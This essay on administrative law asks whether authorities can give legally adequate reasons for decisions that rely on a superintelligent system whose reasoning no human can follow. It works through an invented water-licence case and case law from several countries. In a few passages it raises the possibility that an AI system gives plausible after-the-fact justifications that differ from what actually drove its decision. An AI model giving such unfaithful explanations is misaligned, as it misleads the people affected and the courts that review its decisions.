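# The duty to give reasons when a superintelligent system's reasoning exceeds human comprehension

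## The duty to give reasons and the problem of reasoning no human can follow

The duty to give reasons is a public authority's legal obligation to explain its decisions. Many legal systems impose it in some form. When a tax office disallows a deduction or a council refuses a building permit, the person affected can often demand an explanation, so that she can see whether the decision rests on a mistake and challenge it if it does.

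The duty to give reasons developed around human officials, who can usually explain their thinking in words that other people can follow. An AI system that reasons far better than people do might produce no such explanation. A government that relied on one could have a complete record of how it reached a decision and still be unable to give the applicant reasons that she, her lawyer or a judge could understand. It is unclear whether that government could meet its duty even in part.

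### Administrative decisions and the reasons for them

An administrative decision is one in which a public authority uses a legal power in a particular case, for example to grant a licence or stop a benefit. Legislatures make rules for everybody and courts settle disputes, whereas an administrative body mostly takes rules that already exist and applies them to someone's land, income or immigration status. (In the United States the same body of law also governs the general rules that agencies write, such as limits on air pollution.)

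An authority gives reasons for such a decision by setting out the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, and how it got from these to the outcome. Suppose a council refuses a permit for a market stall. It writes that the pavement is 1.8 metres wide, that the stall would take up one metre of it, and that the bylaw requires 1.5 metres of clear passage. The stallholder can measure the pavement and look up the bylaw. If the council had written only that it refused the permit after careful consideration of all the circumstances, she would have nothing to check.

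Courts use these statements in judicial review, where they examine whether a public decision was lawful, not whether they would have made it themselves. The judge in the stall case starts from the statement of reasons and checks whether the bylaw contains the 1.5-metre rule, whether anybody measured the pavement, and whether anything irrelevant influenced the decision, such as a councillor's cousin owning the rival stall. It is not her job to decide whether a stall would make the street livelier. How full the statement must be depends on the country and the kind of decision.

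Judges can rarely redo the work of the experts whose decisions they review. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) describes the history of American administrative law as a series of attempts to deal with this problem. Since 1887, when Congress set up an expert commission to regulate the railroads, government has needed specialists to handle complicated technology, and courts, Congress and the public have struggled to understand what the specialists do. Requiring reasons and a written record let judges review a decision without replicating the expertise behind it, but they often ended up checking only whether the decision was plausible, not whether it was correct. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who said "When I get so confused, I go with the agency" while the Supreme Court was deliberating over a technical dispute about emissions.

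Writing more doesn't necessarily make a decision easier to understand. US regulators recently took three years to change one number, the limit for fine particles in the air. They had to process 700,000 comments, and they wrote a 200-page preamble even though the statute calls for a concise statement. Caputo argues that this reduces "scrutability", which is outsiders' ability to understand the reasons for a decision and tell who is responsible for it. In his view, scrutability was declining long before agencies had much AI.

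The distinction between motivating and justifying reasons matters a good deal once machines are involved. Motivating reasons are the considerations that actually led the decision-maker to its decision. Justifying reasons are considerations that make a decision right or lawful, whether or not they produced it. If the council turned the stallholder down to protect the councillor's cousin, protecting the cousin is the motivating reason, but the narrow pavement may still be a good justifying one. The two mostly coincide when an official is careful and honest, but nothing guarantees this for a machine, which can generate a respectable justification for almost any result after the fact.

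### What a superintelligent system is

A superintelligent system is an AI system that reasons far better than any human or human institution across most fields that matter to government. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) sets the bar a little lower, at AI agents that generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities. Including institutions in the definition matters for reason-giving because they can divide the work and follow arguments that none of their members could follow alone. If a system outperforms any single hydrologist but a well-funded team could retrace its steps in six months, the obstacle is cost, and the authority using it can hire the team.

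The US government now uses nearly the same term much more broadly. In September 2026 President Trump ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order takes its definition from the existing statute on AI. That statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to pursue objectives that humans set, so a spam filter would qualify. A claimant who receives a federal notice that Super Intelligence helped to process a claim therefore can't tell from it how capable the system was.

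A decision isn't incomprehensible just because a superintelligent system made it. Such a system might refuse a permit for a market stall because the pavement is too narrow, and everyone would understand. The problem arises when the system uses abilities that humans lack, which are presumably why a government would want it.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and the people they govern have roughly comparable minds. Central bankers know more about money than the legislators who oversee them, but the legislators can still judge the bank's performance and take its powers back. A superintelligent authority could reverse this relationship, because it would understand its overseers far better than they understood it. Rost applies six tests to a hypothetical authority of this kind, including legitimacy,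 accountability and whether people can contest what it does, and finds that it fails four. He thinks better institutional design could repair two of the failures but not the other two, one of which is that citizens would be unable to follow the justifications for the power over them.

Caputo is much more hopeful. He expects AI to make government easier to oversee by translating technical material and letting courts and the public query enormous records cheaply. Caputo and Rost disagree less than they appear to, because they have different systems in mind. Most of Caputo's proposals would use current systems to work through material that human experts could master if they had the time. Rost assumes reasoning that humans couldn't follow however much time they had. Which account fits a given decision depends on whether people lack the time to follow the reasoning or the ability.

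### Opacity and incomprehensibility

Reasoning is opaque when people can't follow it because it is secret or because they lack the tools to read it. Disclosure or better tools could fix that. According to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the Washington research institute Brookings, administrators can trace an odd result from a traditional database step by step. When an AI system suggests denying someone a benefit, they may be unable to explain or reproduce the suggestion, and the system's developers may not fully understand it either. The reasoning may still be simple. With the right tool, someone might find that the system had penalised the claimant for moving house twice.

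Reasoning is incomprehensible when no human can follow it even after full disclosure. The closest thing to a real example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced with the company's model Claude and released in November 2026. The whole proof is public as millions of lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, and two organisations that maintain Lean and its library confirmed the result the next day. But *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the written version runs to some 60,000 pages and that Alpöge chose not to publish it, saying he couldn't produce anything readable. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but can't yet explain why.

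Alpöge himself suspects that most of the proof's length is unnecessary, so someone may yet shorten it to a version that people can read. That would show that the obstacle was opacity rather than incomprehensibility, but until someone succeeds, the two look the same from the outside. A public authority that claims its system's reasoning is incomprehensible may only need better tools or more effort to explain it, so a court would have reason to be suspicious of the claim.

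Even when people can't follow one line of reasoning to a conclusion, they may be able to follow another. Another mathematician, who had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than a decade, published his own paper early because of Anthropic's announcement, and it is less than 1,000 pages long. If his argument holds up, people will be able to understand why the hypothesis is true without following Claude's reasoning. In administrative law terms, they would have a justifying reason but still lack the motivating one.

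### Where things stand in late 2026

No superintelligent system decides cases for a state, and Kolt and Rost both discuss it as a future possibility. Governments do, however, use a great deal of ordinary AI. Caputo cites the official inventory for 2025, in which US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI and classed 445 of them as "high-impact". Brookings explains that this label applies to uses in which the AI's output serves as "the principal basis" for an outcome.

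The inventory includes projects at every stage of development. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, about half, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The inventory is also far from complete, because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to report and other agencies can leave out national security uses, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The rate of growth is uncertain too. GovExec gives a rise of 105% in a year and Brookings 69%, apparently because they start from different totals for 2024.

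A system can be labelled "high-impact" without deciding anybody's case. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445, and its list includes software that summarises clinical data and a voice bot for a call centre. The label can also miss uses that matter. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024 and then downgraded in 2025, including machine learning that triages threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of them, the agency explained the downgrade by saying that the AI did not form the principal basis for a decision. That may be accurate, but a triage tool affects which threats an agent looks at first, and a person who ends up under investigation might reasonably want to know why her name was near the top.

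Agencies also lack some of the paperwork that an explanation would draw on. They must provide information about testing, impact assessments, monitoring and appeals for high-impact uses, but Brookings found some of it missing for more than 85% of the deployed ones. There are also fewer people to do the explaining, since the government, as Caputo points out, is cutting its expert workforce as it adopts the technology. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT security official at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an adviser at Customs and Border Protection took the opposite view at the same event. Rojas was talking about software agents with minimal privileges on computer networks, not decisions on farmers' applications,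 but an office that handles applications could run short of staff in the same way.

AI reasoning that readers can't follow has advanced further in mathematics than in government. The Riemann proof came after OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, counts about 45% of those papers as having Lean code. Landymore describes the OpenAI proofs as similarly hard to understand. AI output already feeds into official decisions, and AI already produces reasoning that few people, if any, have understood, but no government is known to have based a decision about a particular person on such reasoning.

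### The water licence example

An invented case shows what the combination might look like. No such planner exists, and the numbers are chosen to be easy.

A water authority manages a river with the help of a superintelligent planner, which forecasts that 100 units of water will be available each day. The town must have 60, and the plan leaves 30 in the river. A farm applies for a licence to take 15. The authority refuses because the total would be 105, five more than the forecast.

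The farmer can do that sum in her head, but no hydrologist can follow the reasoning behind the forecast. The authority has already published the planner's entire working, so it has nothing more to disclose. The refusal depends on the forecast, because if it had been 105, there would have been enough water for everyone.

The river's 30 is a different sort of number because it depends on a value judgement. A biologist might be able to say what would happen to the fish at 30 units and at 25, but no measurement can settle whether saving a farm's crop is worth losing some of the fish. People don't need superhuman intelligence to understand that judgement or object to it. It also decides the case as much as the forecast does. If the river got 25, the total would be exactly 100 and the farm would get its water, so the farmer might well want to know who picked 30.

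Her refusal is also one line in a much larger schedule of who may draw water, where and when. The schedule must meet 400 written requirements. Anyone can read each requirement, but no one at the authority can follow how the planner found a schedule that meets all 400, just as no one there can follow the forecast.

The authority now has to write to the farmer. It could send her the sum, which is correct but leaves out nearly everything she would want to dispute. It could instead send her the planner's full working, but she couldn't read it. Which part of this refusal can the authority give reasons for, and what kind of reasons can it give?

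## What the law requires of a statement of reasons

Before the water authority writes to the farmer, its lawyers need to know whether the law entitles her to reasons and, if so, what the letter must contain. The answers vary by country, but the leading courts agree on more than one might expect. None of their judgments on the general duty involved a machine whose reasoning exceeded its users' comprehension, so they can be applied to the planner only by analogy.

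### When an authority owes reasons

The European Union has the broadest written rule. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU's legal acts to state their reasons, and Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights includes the duty to give reasons in the right to good administration. These articles apply to the EU's own institutions. When national authorities apply EU law, the Court of Justice holds them to a similar duty as a general principle.

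Several European states impose a similar duty by statute. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act requires reasons for written administrative acts. France requires them for unfavourable decisions about individuals, and Denmark for written decisions that give a party less than she asked for. A written refusal of a water licence would fall under all of these laws. The German act excuses an authority that produces decisions in bulk or with automatic equipment, but only if the circumstances of the case don't call for reasons. That exception suits pension notices printed by the thousand, but it would hardly cover a refusal that leaves a farmer without water.

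In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency that denies a written request to give at least a brief statement of its grounds. Canadian courts derive the duty from procedural fairness, which requires written reasons only in some cases.

English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons. Lord Carnwath restated this in the UK Supreme Court's *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), the leading modern judgment, but added that fairness sometimes requires reasons even where no statute does. Statutes impose the duty in many cases. For example, a council that refuses planning permission must state its full reasons "clearly and precisely".

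The best-known exception is *Doody*, which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided in 1993. Prisoners serving mandatory life sentences for murder were told the minimum period they had to serve before the Parole Board could consider releasing them, but not why the Home Secretary had chosen it. Lord Mustill compared this to the pronouncement of a distant oracle. The prisoner never met the Home Secretary and couldn't fathom how his mind was working. The Lords held that the refusal to give reasons was unfair. They also held, in a passage that the UK Supreme Court later relied on, that without the reasoning a prisoner had virtually no way to find out whether the decision contained an error that a court could correct.

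Courts made other exceptions on similar grounds. Oxford University Press' *Reasons*, a set of case notes, describes a board that awarded a prison officer less than half the compensation he would have received from an employment tribunal, without explaining the figure. The Court of Appeal required the board to give reasons because it was acting like a court and the officer could not appeal its decision.

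The English High Court has held that fairness alone did not require a funding council to give reasons for its low rating of a dental institute's research, because the rating was an informed exercise of academic judgement. A government could argue that a superintelligent planner's forecast is expert judgement of the same kind. But the farmer's position looks closer to the life prisoner's, because other academics could have read the institute's papers and disputed the rating, while no hydrologist can follow the planner's reasoning well enough to dispute it.

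### What an adequate statement contains

English courts take their test for adequate reasons from the House of Lords' decision in *South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter* (2004). Mrs Porter, a Romany woman, lived in a mobile home on protected Green Belt land that she owned but had no planning permission to live on. A planning inspector gave her permission. He explained in a few paragraphs that she was seriously ill, was a gypsy and had no other site to go to, and that together these facts amounted to the "very special circumstances" the policy required. The Court of Appeal quashed the permission because it wanted a much fuller analysis, but the Lords restored it. Lord Brown accepted that other inspectors might have decided differently, but he saw "no mystery as to what moved the inspector".

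Later courts quote his summary of the law. Reasons must be intelligible and adequate. They must enable the reader to understand why the authority decided as it did, what it concluded on the "principal important controversial issues", and how it resolved any issue of law or fact. They can be brief and leave out minor considerations, but they must not raise a substantial doubt about whether the authority made a legal error, such as misunderstanding a policy. They should also help a disappointed applicant judge whether another application might succeed. A challenger must show that the inadequate reasons caused her substantial prejudice.

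The amount of detail required depends on the issues in the case. The House of Lords rejected the idea that important decisions need a higher standard of reasoning, so the farmer can't demand a longer letter merely because the refusal might ruin her.

This test is fairly easy to meet for the part of her refusal that rests on a value judgement. Whether Mrs Porter's hardship outweighed the harm to the Green Belt was mainly a value judgement, and a short explanation was enough. If the water authority wrote that it had reserved 30 units for the river because it ranked the survival of the fish above the yield of one farm, an English court would probably not ask for much more. But somebody at the authority would need to have made that judgement. The authority could not give this reason if the planner chose the 30 units and nobody asked why.

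The forecast is harder. Suppose the farmer's own hydrologist predicts 105 units a day. The whole case then depends on a disputed fact, and the authority has to disclose how it resolved the dispute. It could write that it preferred the planner's figure, which describes how it chose between the two forecasts but doesn't tell the farmer what is wrong with hers. No leading English case settles whether such an answer would be enough. If she doesn't dispute the forecast, the authority is allowed to say very little about it, because reasons need to cover only the main issues. Yet she may fail to dispute it because she can find nothing in the planner's working to challenge.

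In *Dover*, the UK Supreme Court upheld an order quashing a planning permission because the council had not adequately explained its decision. A developer wanted to build 521 homes in a protected valley in Kent. In a report of about 135 pages, the council's planning officers recommended cutting the number to 365 to spare the most exposed part of the landscape. They advised that the smaller scheme would still be financially viable, but the developer's consultants disagreed. After an evening's debate, the councillors approved all 521. The minutes recorded a fear that a smaller scheme might not be viable and a belief that "effective screening" would limit the damage to the view, although the officers had advised that screening would be largely ineffective. The councillors did not explain why they rejected that advice or why they preferred the developer's figures.

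If the councillors had followed their officers' advice, the result would probably have been different, because a court will usually treat the officers' report as the committee's own reasons. A water authority that accepts the planner's schedule resembles a committee that accepts a report, except that anyone could read the Dover report in a weekend. Lord Carnwath also wrote that councillors who depart from their officers' advice must have reasons that are "capable of articulation, and open to public scrutiny". By analogy, an official who overruled the planner and gave the farmer her water might have to explain why she thought the planner was wrong, and she could not. Following the planner would then be easier to justify in writing than overruling it, even though the authority understood neither choice very well.

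The continental formulas are shorter but similar. The EU's Court of Justice asks for a clear and unequivocal account of the institution's reasoning, so that the people concerned can know the reasons and the court can review them. The account need not cover every relevant fact and point of law. French law requires a written statement of the considerations of law and fact behind the decision. The German and Danish statutes add a requirement for discretionary decisions. A German authority should indicate the considerations that guided its discretion, and a Danish one must state the main ones. Either rule would oblige the water authority to say something about its choice of 30 units for the river.

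That choice may also deserve scrutiny beyond judicial review. Mendes, writing about EU agencies, points out that some legislation lets an agency give meaning to the law it applies and so define what the public interest requires. Deciding how much of the river the fish need is a small power of this type. Mendes argues that such powers may require rethinking the purpose of procedural duties such as giving reasons, because judicial oversight may not be the main way to keep the powers within constitutional bounds.

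In *State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. The road safety agency had withdrawn a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. It had concluded that the rule would save few lives because carmakers would mostly install automatic belts that drivers could detach. The Court found the withdrawal arbitrary, in part because the agency had never considered simply requiring airbags. Courts will still uphold a decision that is less than ideally clear if they can reasonably discern the agency's reasoning.

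Canada's test is the hardest one for the planner to pass. In 2014 an official cancelled the citizenship certificate of Alexander Vavilov, who was born in Toronto to Russian intelligence agents living under false names. The official relied on a statutory exception for children of foreign diplomats and other "representatives or employees" of foreign governments. In *Minister of Citizenship and Immigration v. Alexander Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada held that it was unreasonable to apply the exception to parents who had no diplomatic privileges and immunities. The Court also restated how judges should review administrative decisions. They must begin with the reasons and try to understand how the decision-maker reached its conclusion. They must be able to trace the reasoning without finding a fatal flaw in its logic, and to find a line of analysis that could reasonably lead from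 the evidence to the result. If the reasons don't explain an essential element of the decision and judges can't infer the rationale from the record, the decision will generally fail.

For the water authority, the forecast is an essential element. Its rationale is in the record, because the authority has published all of it, but no judge could trace it. The authority might reply that the Supreme Court of Canada also told judges to respect expertise and not to hold reasons to a standard of perfection, but the Court meant expertise that decision-makers demonstrate through their reasons. *The Vavilov Framework II*, a commentary on the specialist blog Administrative Law Matters, also stresses the word "demonstrated". On this reading, being cleverer than the judge does not by itself entitle a planner to deference. The Court had no occasion to consider whether a long record of accurate forecasts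 could count as a demonstration.

Canadian decision-makers must also show, through their reasons, that they listened to the parties, according to Administrative Law Matters' *The Meaning of Reasonableness Review after Vavilov*. A letter that repeated the planner's figure without mentioning the farmer's rival forecast would fall short. Mondaq's *Don't just do it—justify it* reports that, after *Vavilov*, the Supreme Court found the decision in *Pepa v. Canada* unreasonable partly because the tribunal had relied on precedents without justifying why they applied to the case.

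### Whose reasons count, and from when

Courts in several countries are wary of reasons that appear only after the decision, though some more than others.

The classic American authority is *Chenery*. The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped the managers of a utility company from profiting on shares they bought while the company was reorganising. The Commission relied on what it took to be established judge-made principles, but the Supreme Court decided in 1943 that they didn't support the order. The Commission's lawyers offered better grounds, drawn from its experience with reorganisations, but the Court refused to consider them because the Commission itself had not relied on them. The Court sent the case back, the Commission reached the same result on the new grounds, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947. The rule therefore gives a claimant a fresh decision by the right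 body, for reasons that body adopts as its own, but she may still lose.

The Supreme Court of Canada follows a similar principle. The decision-maker must actually have justified the outcome to the people it affects, even if the outcome could be justified. A reviewing court may not ordinarily fill a fundamental gap in the reasons with its own. An authority also may not give someone inadequate reasons and then defend the decision with internal records that person never saw.

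In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court rejected an agency's reason even though the agency had given it when it made its decision. The Commerce Secretary had said he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights law. The Court accepted that the evidence could have supported adding the question, but found his explanation contrived and sent the matter back to the agency. Judges normally don't look behind stated reasons, and the Court treated the case as unusual.

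English courts are reluctant to accept late reasons too. In *Dover* the council argued that it could supply its reasons after the decision. The UK Supreme Court observed that the council had not tried to do so in nearly three years, which perhaps showed how hard it was to reconstruct the committee's reasoning. The minutes gave the views of three councillors, and nobody could be sure that the majority had shared them.

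In Germany, an authority that left out its reasons can generally supply them during litigation, up to the end of the last stage at which a court examines the facts. The EU's Court of Justice is stricter and in principle expects the authority to give its reasons with the decision. The German approach makes sense for an official who had reasons and forgot to write them down. It would be riskier with a system that can write a persuasive new account for each hearing, and a court would want to know which account, if any, existed when the authority made its decision.

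None of these cases prevents an authority from using someone else's draft. Councils routinely adopt their officers' reports, and the water authority could presumably let the planner write the letter to the farmer. It is less clear what an official adopts when she signs a paragraph about a forecast she can't follow. She can confirm that the authority relied on the planner, but she can hardly vouch for the planner's reasoning.

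### Rules for automated decisions

Legislators have also written rules specifically for decisions by machines. The most developed are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which covers companies as well as public bodies. These rules apply when someone uses personal data to make a decision solely by automated means and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The person affected can then ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, until the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled the point in a case about a phone contract.

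In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company turned down a customer because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked the credit agency how it had reached that result, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. The Viennese court hearing her case suspected that this information was untrue. A court-appointed expert thought she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value that each factor had contributed, and a list of scores from the months before and after hers so that she could check the answer.

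The CJEU held that she had a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, because its main purpose is to let her contest the decision. She needs to understand which of her data the system used and how far different data would have changed the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough.

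The water authority could easily meet part of this requirement by telling the farmer that a request for 10 units would have brought the total to exactly 100 and that she would have got her licence. She could understand and act on that without knowing any hydrology. Under the ruling, the authority could not just send her the planner's full working. The judges assumed that somewhere between the formula and the complete description there is a short, accurate explanation that an ordinary person can follow. That is a safe assumption for a credit score, but there may be no such explanation of the forecast, and the ruling doesn't address that case.

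A company can't refuse to answer simply because it considers its method a trade secret. *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a note from the Swiss banking law centre CDBF, explains that business secrecy doesn't prevent disclosure to the authority or court, which must weigh the competing interests. Such disclosure helps when a method is secret, but if no human can follow a forecast, a judge will understand it no better than the farmer does.

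The GDPR right also protects only human beings, so a farm that applied as a company couldn't use it, and it covers only personal data, which doesn't include river levels. The decision must be solely automated, but the CJEU has read that condition broadly. In *SCHUFA* (2023), it held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The right might therefore still apply if an official merely countersigned the planner's refusals.

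The UK has had its own version since 5 February 2026, when Article 22C of the UK GDPR took effect. It applies when an organisation uses personal data to take a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must give the person affected information about the decision, let her make representations and contest it, and enable her to obtain human intervention. The article requires "information" and doesn't mention an explanation, so the courts will have to decide how much she is owed. British judges may take the CJEU's ruling into account but don't have to follow it. The human who intervenes could check the farmer's sum, notice that a clerk had typed 15 for 10, or reconsider the river's share, but couldn't check the forecast.

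France requires an authority to say when it has based an individual decision on an algorithm. On request, it must also disclose in intelligible form how far the algorithm contributed, what data it processed, and which parameters and weightings it applied to the person's situation. These requirements suit a formula for allocating school places, but a superintelligent planner might have no parameter that corresponds to anything a farmer would recognise. France applies a stricter rule to self-learning systems. Germany restricts automation itself, permitting fully automated administrative acts only where legislation allows them and the authority has no discretion. If the law leaves the river's share to the authority's discretion, a German planner couldn't refuse the farm on its own.

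The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision isn't fully automated. Under Article 86, a person can ask the organisation using a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the uses listed in an annex to the Act, including welfare benefits, policing and migration. It probably wouldn't help the farmer, because the annex doesn't mention water licences. The annex does list AI used as a safety component in the water supply, but Article 86 excludes that category.

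Under the Act as passed, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones the chapter on high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses in the annex. The proposal gave no new date for Article 86, which is in a different chapter. But the postponed chapter contains the provision that classifies systems as high-risk, and without that classification Article 86 has little to apply to. Someone who invoked the right during the postponement would have to persuade a court that it can apply before the classification provision does.

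### The requirements, and which of them need a reader

The legal systems differ over when a duty arises, how strictly they treat late reasons and how closely judges must be able to retrace the reasoning, but none requires the decision-maker to set out every step of its thought. The House of Lords required reasons only on the main issues, the Supreme Court of Canada warned against hunting for errors line by line, and the CJEU held that a description of every step would fail the test. Omissions alone therefore do not make a superintelligent system's reasons inadequate.

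The table below combines the requirements from these systems, though not every country imposes all of them. The middle column shows which ones depend on the applicant, an official or a judge being able to follow the reasoning.

| What the statement must do | Needs a reader who can follow the reasoning? | In the water case |
|---|---|---|
| Make sense to the person affected | Yes | The sum does; the forecast doesn't |
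| Give a conclusion on each main disputed point | No | "We find that 100 units will be available" |
| Show how the authority resolved disputed facts | Yes, unless a court accepts reliance on the planner as an answer | Why 100 and not the farmer's 105 |
| Respond to the applicant's arguments | Partly | Easy for an argument about the fish, hard for one about the forecast |
| State the main considerations behind a discretionary choice | No, if a person made the choice | Why the river gets 30 |
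| Reveal legal errors | Partly | Anyone can spot the wrong rule; an irrelevant factor could hide inside the forecast |
| Let a court trace a path from the evidence to the result | Yes | The path stops at the forecast |
| Come from the authority itself | Partly | An official can sign the letter but can't vouch for all of it |
| Rest on reasons that existed when the authority decided | No | A dated record would do |
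| Explain the procedure and principles actually applied to personal data | Yes | How the planner used her application |
| Show how different personal data would have changed the result | No | A request for 10 units would have succeeded |
| Help the applicant judge her chances with another application | No | She can apply for 10 |

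## What reasons are for, and which purposes need understanding

If the water authority can't explain the forecast, it will want to send the farmer something else, such as a summary or evidence that the planner is usually right. How good a substitute that is depends on why she wants the explanation. If she wants to catch mistakes, another way of catching them might work just as well, but a substitute might not be enough if she thinks the state owes her an account of why it is letting her crop fail.

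Courts tend to focus on the consequences of giving reasons, such as keeping officials accountable. *Reasoned Administration* (Mashaw, 2007) compares American and EU law and finds this emphasis in both. Neither offers much explanation of why a person might be entitled to reasons for her own sake.

### Contesting a decision and finding errors in it

An applicant who is refused a licence usually has no power over the official who refused it, but Mashaw points out that the official's superiors, the legislature and the courts do. They can make the official regret a bad decision, but they can't watch every decision. Applicants with a right to reasons do some of the watching for them, because applicants have a strong motive to spot mistakes and complain about them.

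The US Supreme Court gave a similarly practical justification in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about hearings for welfare recipients. A decision must rest on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and the decision-maker should state reasons to show that it does. Otherwise the decision-maker could hold a hearing and then ignore what was presented there.

To contest the refusal, the farmer has to understand what it was based on, but she doesn't have to find the errors herself. A lawyer can find the misread statute and a hydrologist can find the badly placed river gauge, even if she never fully understands either point. She knows the refusal was based on the forecast, but she can't hire anyone who is able to check the forecast for errors.

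A court looking for errors is in much the same position. The judge must understand which rule the authority applied and what it took into account, since those are questions of law, but can rely on experts for the rest. The judge can also discover an error without following the reasoning. If an independent test showed that the forecast was far too low, the judge would know that something had gone wrong, even without knowing which step was at fault.

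American due process law makes this way of thinking explicit. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide which procedures a hearing needs by weighing the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistaken decision and how far another procedure would reduce it, and the burden on the government. On that approach, a thousand pages of working that nobody can follow would hardly help the farmer, but a test that caught bad forecasts could help a great deal, even without explaining them. This leaves plenty of room for substitutes, but it also makes the right to reasons fragile. If reasons matter only because they reduce errors, a government can stop giving them once it finds a cheaper way to reduce errors. Mashaw objects to treating the right as "parasitic" on other rights and institutions.

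People also use reasons to plan. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, describes what different people want to know about an automated decision. The public may ask what the technology is and why the government adopted it, and regulators may ask much the same in more detail. The person affected often wants to know the basis for the decision about her, so that she can challenge it, compare it with decisions about other people, and know what to do next time.

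The stated reasons have to be faithful for the farmer to use them in these ways. Suppose the letter gives the low forecast as the reason, but the planner refused the farm because farms with old pumps tend to take more than their share. She would wait for a wet year, apply again and be refused again, when she should have bought a new pump.

### Disciplining the decision-maker

Reasons can improve a decision before anybody reads them. *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* (Sarid and Ben-Zvi, 2023) quotes an English appeal judge who said that a requirement to give reasons "concentrates the mind". *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) describes two ways the requirement is supposed to affect judges: writing makes them deliberate more, and the written reasons make them more accountable.

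An official who writes out her reasons for a refusal may realize that she never found out how much water the fish need. Writing them out can help her even if nobody else reads them, provided she understands her own reasoning. The planner probably wouldn't benefit in the same way, particularly if it writes the letter after it has settled the schedule. An official who just signs the planner's paragraph won't discover much either. Accountability depends on a reader who can tell a good argument from a bad one, and no reader can do that for the forecast.

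Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, described another sort of discipline in his article "Giving Reasons" (1995). A reason is normally more general than the decision it supports, so an authority that gives one commits itself, to some extent, to deciding similar cases the same way. If the water authority tells the farmer that the river must keep 30 units in dry months, it can't easily let a golf course take the river down to 25 in August. Anyone who reads both letters can point out the inconsistency without knowing any hydrology. But giving "the forecast was 100" as the reason commits the authority to very little, because next month the planner will produce a different number that nobody will understand either.

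### Respecting the person affected

Mashaw finds a deeper purpose for giving reasons in the work of the philosopher John Gardner, who argued that rational beings can't help wanting there to have been adequate reasons for what they did, since without reasons their lives make no sense to them. Mashaw applies this to government, arguing that an authority that coerces someone without giving reasons treats her as "a mere object of the law or political power". This would be true even if the decision were correct and no court would overturn it.

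Sarid and Ben-Zvi apply the argument to machine learning algorithms whose predictions people can't explain or independently verify. Some defenders of these algorithms say it is enough to explain how the programmers designed them. In reply, Sarid and Ben-Zvi imagine an official who denies somebody benefits and refuses to say why, explaining only who appointed her, under which laws, and how careful she is to avoid bias. Her account may be true and thorough, but the claimant still doesn't know why the official denied the benefits. A description of an algorithm's training data has the same defect, because it explains the system rather than the decision the claimant asked about.

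Sarid and Ben-Zvi reject another defence, that human brains are black boxes too. People who ask an official for reasons want to know what she thought counted in favour of the decision, not what her neurons were doing, and she can usually tell them. She may lie or be mistaken about her motives, but lawyers can challenge her account because they think in much the same way as she does.

On this view, the person affected must understand the reasons. Taken literally, that would mean the state disrespects everyone who can't follow their own tax calculation. It seems more plausible that the explanation must be one humans can understand, so that the person affected could learn enough to follow it or ask someone she trusts. The farmer is worse off than the confused taxpayer, who can at least ask an accountant to go through the figures with her.

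The authority can still treat the farmer as a rational person for much of the letter. It can show her the sum, tell her why it put the fish first, and admit that it can't explain the forecast. Sarid and Ben-Zvi call the missing explanation a normative cost, but think it reasonable to believe that the algorithms are useful enough to justify it in many cases. If the planner's forecasts kept the town from running dry, that could well justify using them, but the farmer would still have lost something, and the authority shouldn't pretend otherwise.

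### Explanations or better decisions

Some scholars think people are entitled to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Cox calls this the Better Decision Argument and contrasts it with Arguments from Explanation, which favour human decision-makers because machines can't give the explanations people need. Cox thinks both arguments overlook normative uncertainty, or uncertainty about what one ought to do, which a person can have even when she knows all the facts.

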